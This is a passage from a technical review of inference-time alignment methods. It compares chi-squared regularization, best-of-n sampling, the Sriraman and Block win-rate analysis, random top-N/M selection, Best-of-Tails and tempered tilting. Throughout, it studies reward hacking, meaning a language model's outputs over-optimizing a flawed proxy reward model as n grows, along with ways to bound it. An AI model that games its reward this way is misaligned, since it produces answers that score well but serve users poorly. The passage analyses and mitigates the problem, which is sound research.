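Maximizing E[r] − (1/β)·χ²(π‖π_ref) gives each answer the weight (β/2)·(r − ν), or zero if this is negative, where the threshold ν is chosen so that the weights average 1. The weight rises linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. In the earlier example, where one answer in a million has a high reward, the tilted policy with β = 1 returns that answer 99.8% of the time, while the chi-squared policy returns it about 11 times in a million.

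By this measure, best-of-n can be safer than the tilted policy it is meant to approximate. Without ties, the square-root factor for best-of-n is n/√(2n−1), or 5.7 at n = 64. For the tilted policy at the same KL, with normally distributed proxy rewards, the factor is 24. The factor for best-of-n still grows with n, so the guarantee for best-of-n gets worse.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion by judging policies by win rate. They measure the proxy's error, ε, as the share of random answer pairs that it ranks differently from the true reward, with a half-penalty when only one of the two rewards gives a tie. Best-of-n can make any answer at most n times as likely as it is under π_ref, so it can increase the loss from these ranking errors roughly n-fold. A larger n also makes it easier to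 match a good comparison policy. With n tuned to balance these effects, best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor among all methods that only sample from π_ref and score the results.

The two results are compatible because one concerns win rate and the other concerns expected true reward. If best-of-n returns a disastrous answer 1% of the time, those answers lower its win rate by at most one percentage point, however bad they are, but they can lower its expected true reward much more. Sriraman and Block also note that tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed the chi-squared method in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, either in quality or in the number of samples it needed. Huang and colleagues had also found tuned best-of-n to be optimal for right-or-wrong rewards.

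A large n can still cause reward hacking when performance is measured by win rate. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block draw N answers and return a random one from the top N/M, rounded up. With M = 16 and N = 160, they choose from the ten best. As N grows, the policy approaches π_ref restricted to the top 1/M of answers, and its guarantee does not get worse. The limiting policy is less KL-efficient than best-of-n. With M = 16, it has the same proxy win rate as best-of-31 but a divergence of 2.77 nats instead of 2.47. But it makes no answer more than 16 times as likely as under π_ref, compared with 31 times for best-of-31.

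*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) sets the weights for each prompt between exponential and linear. The method scales the proxy scores to between 0 and 1 and uses the highest scores to estimate κ, which measures how crowded the answers are near the maximum. It sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a tuning constant. If high scores are rare, α is close to 1 and the weights are nearly exponential. If many answers score near the maximum, which the paper calls a heavy tail, α is close to 2 and the weights are nearly linear.

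The experiments covered mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, with n up to 1,024. True reward often fell at large n under best-of-n and soft best-of-n, and levelled off early under the chi-squared method. Best-of-Tails reached higher true rewards than the chi-squared method and did not decline at large n. However, κ describes only the proxy scores, so it cannot show whether the reward model's high scores are correct.

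The comparison may also be unfair to chi-squared regularization. Hsu and colleagues' formulas leave out the adjustable threshold ν. Without it, linear weighting can raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of 1 divided by the average score, or 2 if scores average 0.5. If the experiments used these formulas, this limit could explain why the chi-squared method levelled off so early.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* combines the exponential tilt with a change to the reference model's temperature. If the temperature T applies to whole answers, the target is proportional to π_ref^(1/T)·exp(β r). This is the ordinary tilted policy for the reward r + (1/T − 1)·(log π_ref)/β. If one answer is 1,000 times as likely as another under π_ref, setting T = 0.8 multiplies that ratio by 5.6. This helps if the reward model mostly overrates answers that the reference model rarely produces. Lowering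 the temperature of each token only approximates this target, because the sampler normalizes the probabilities separately at every step.
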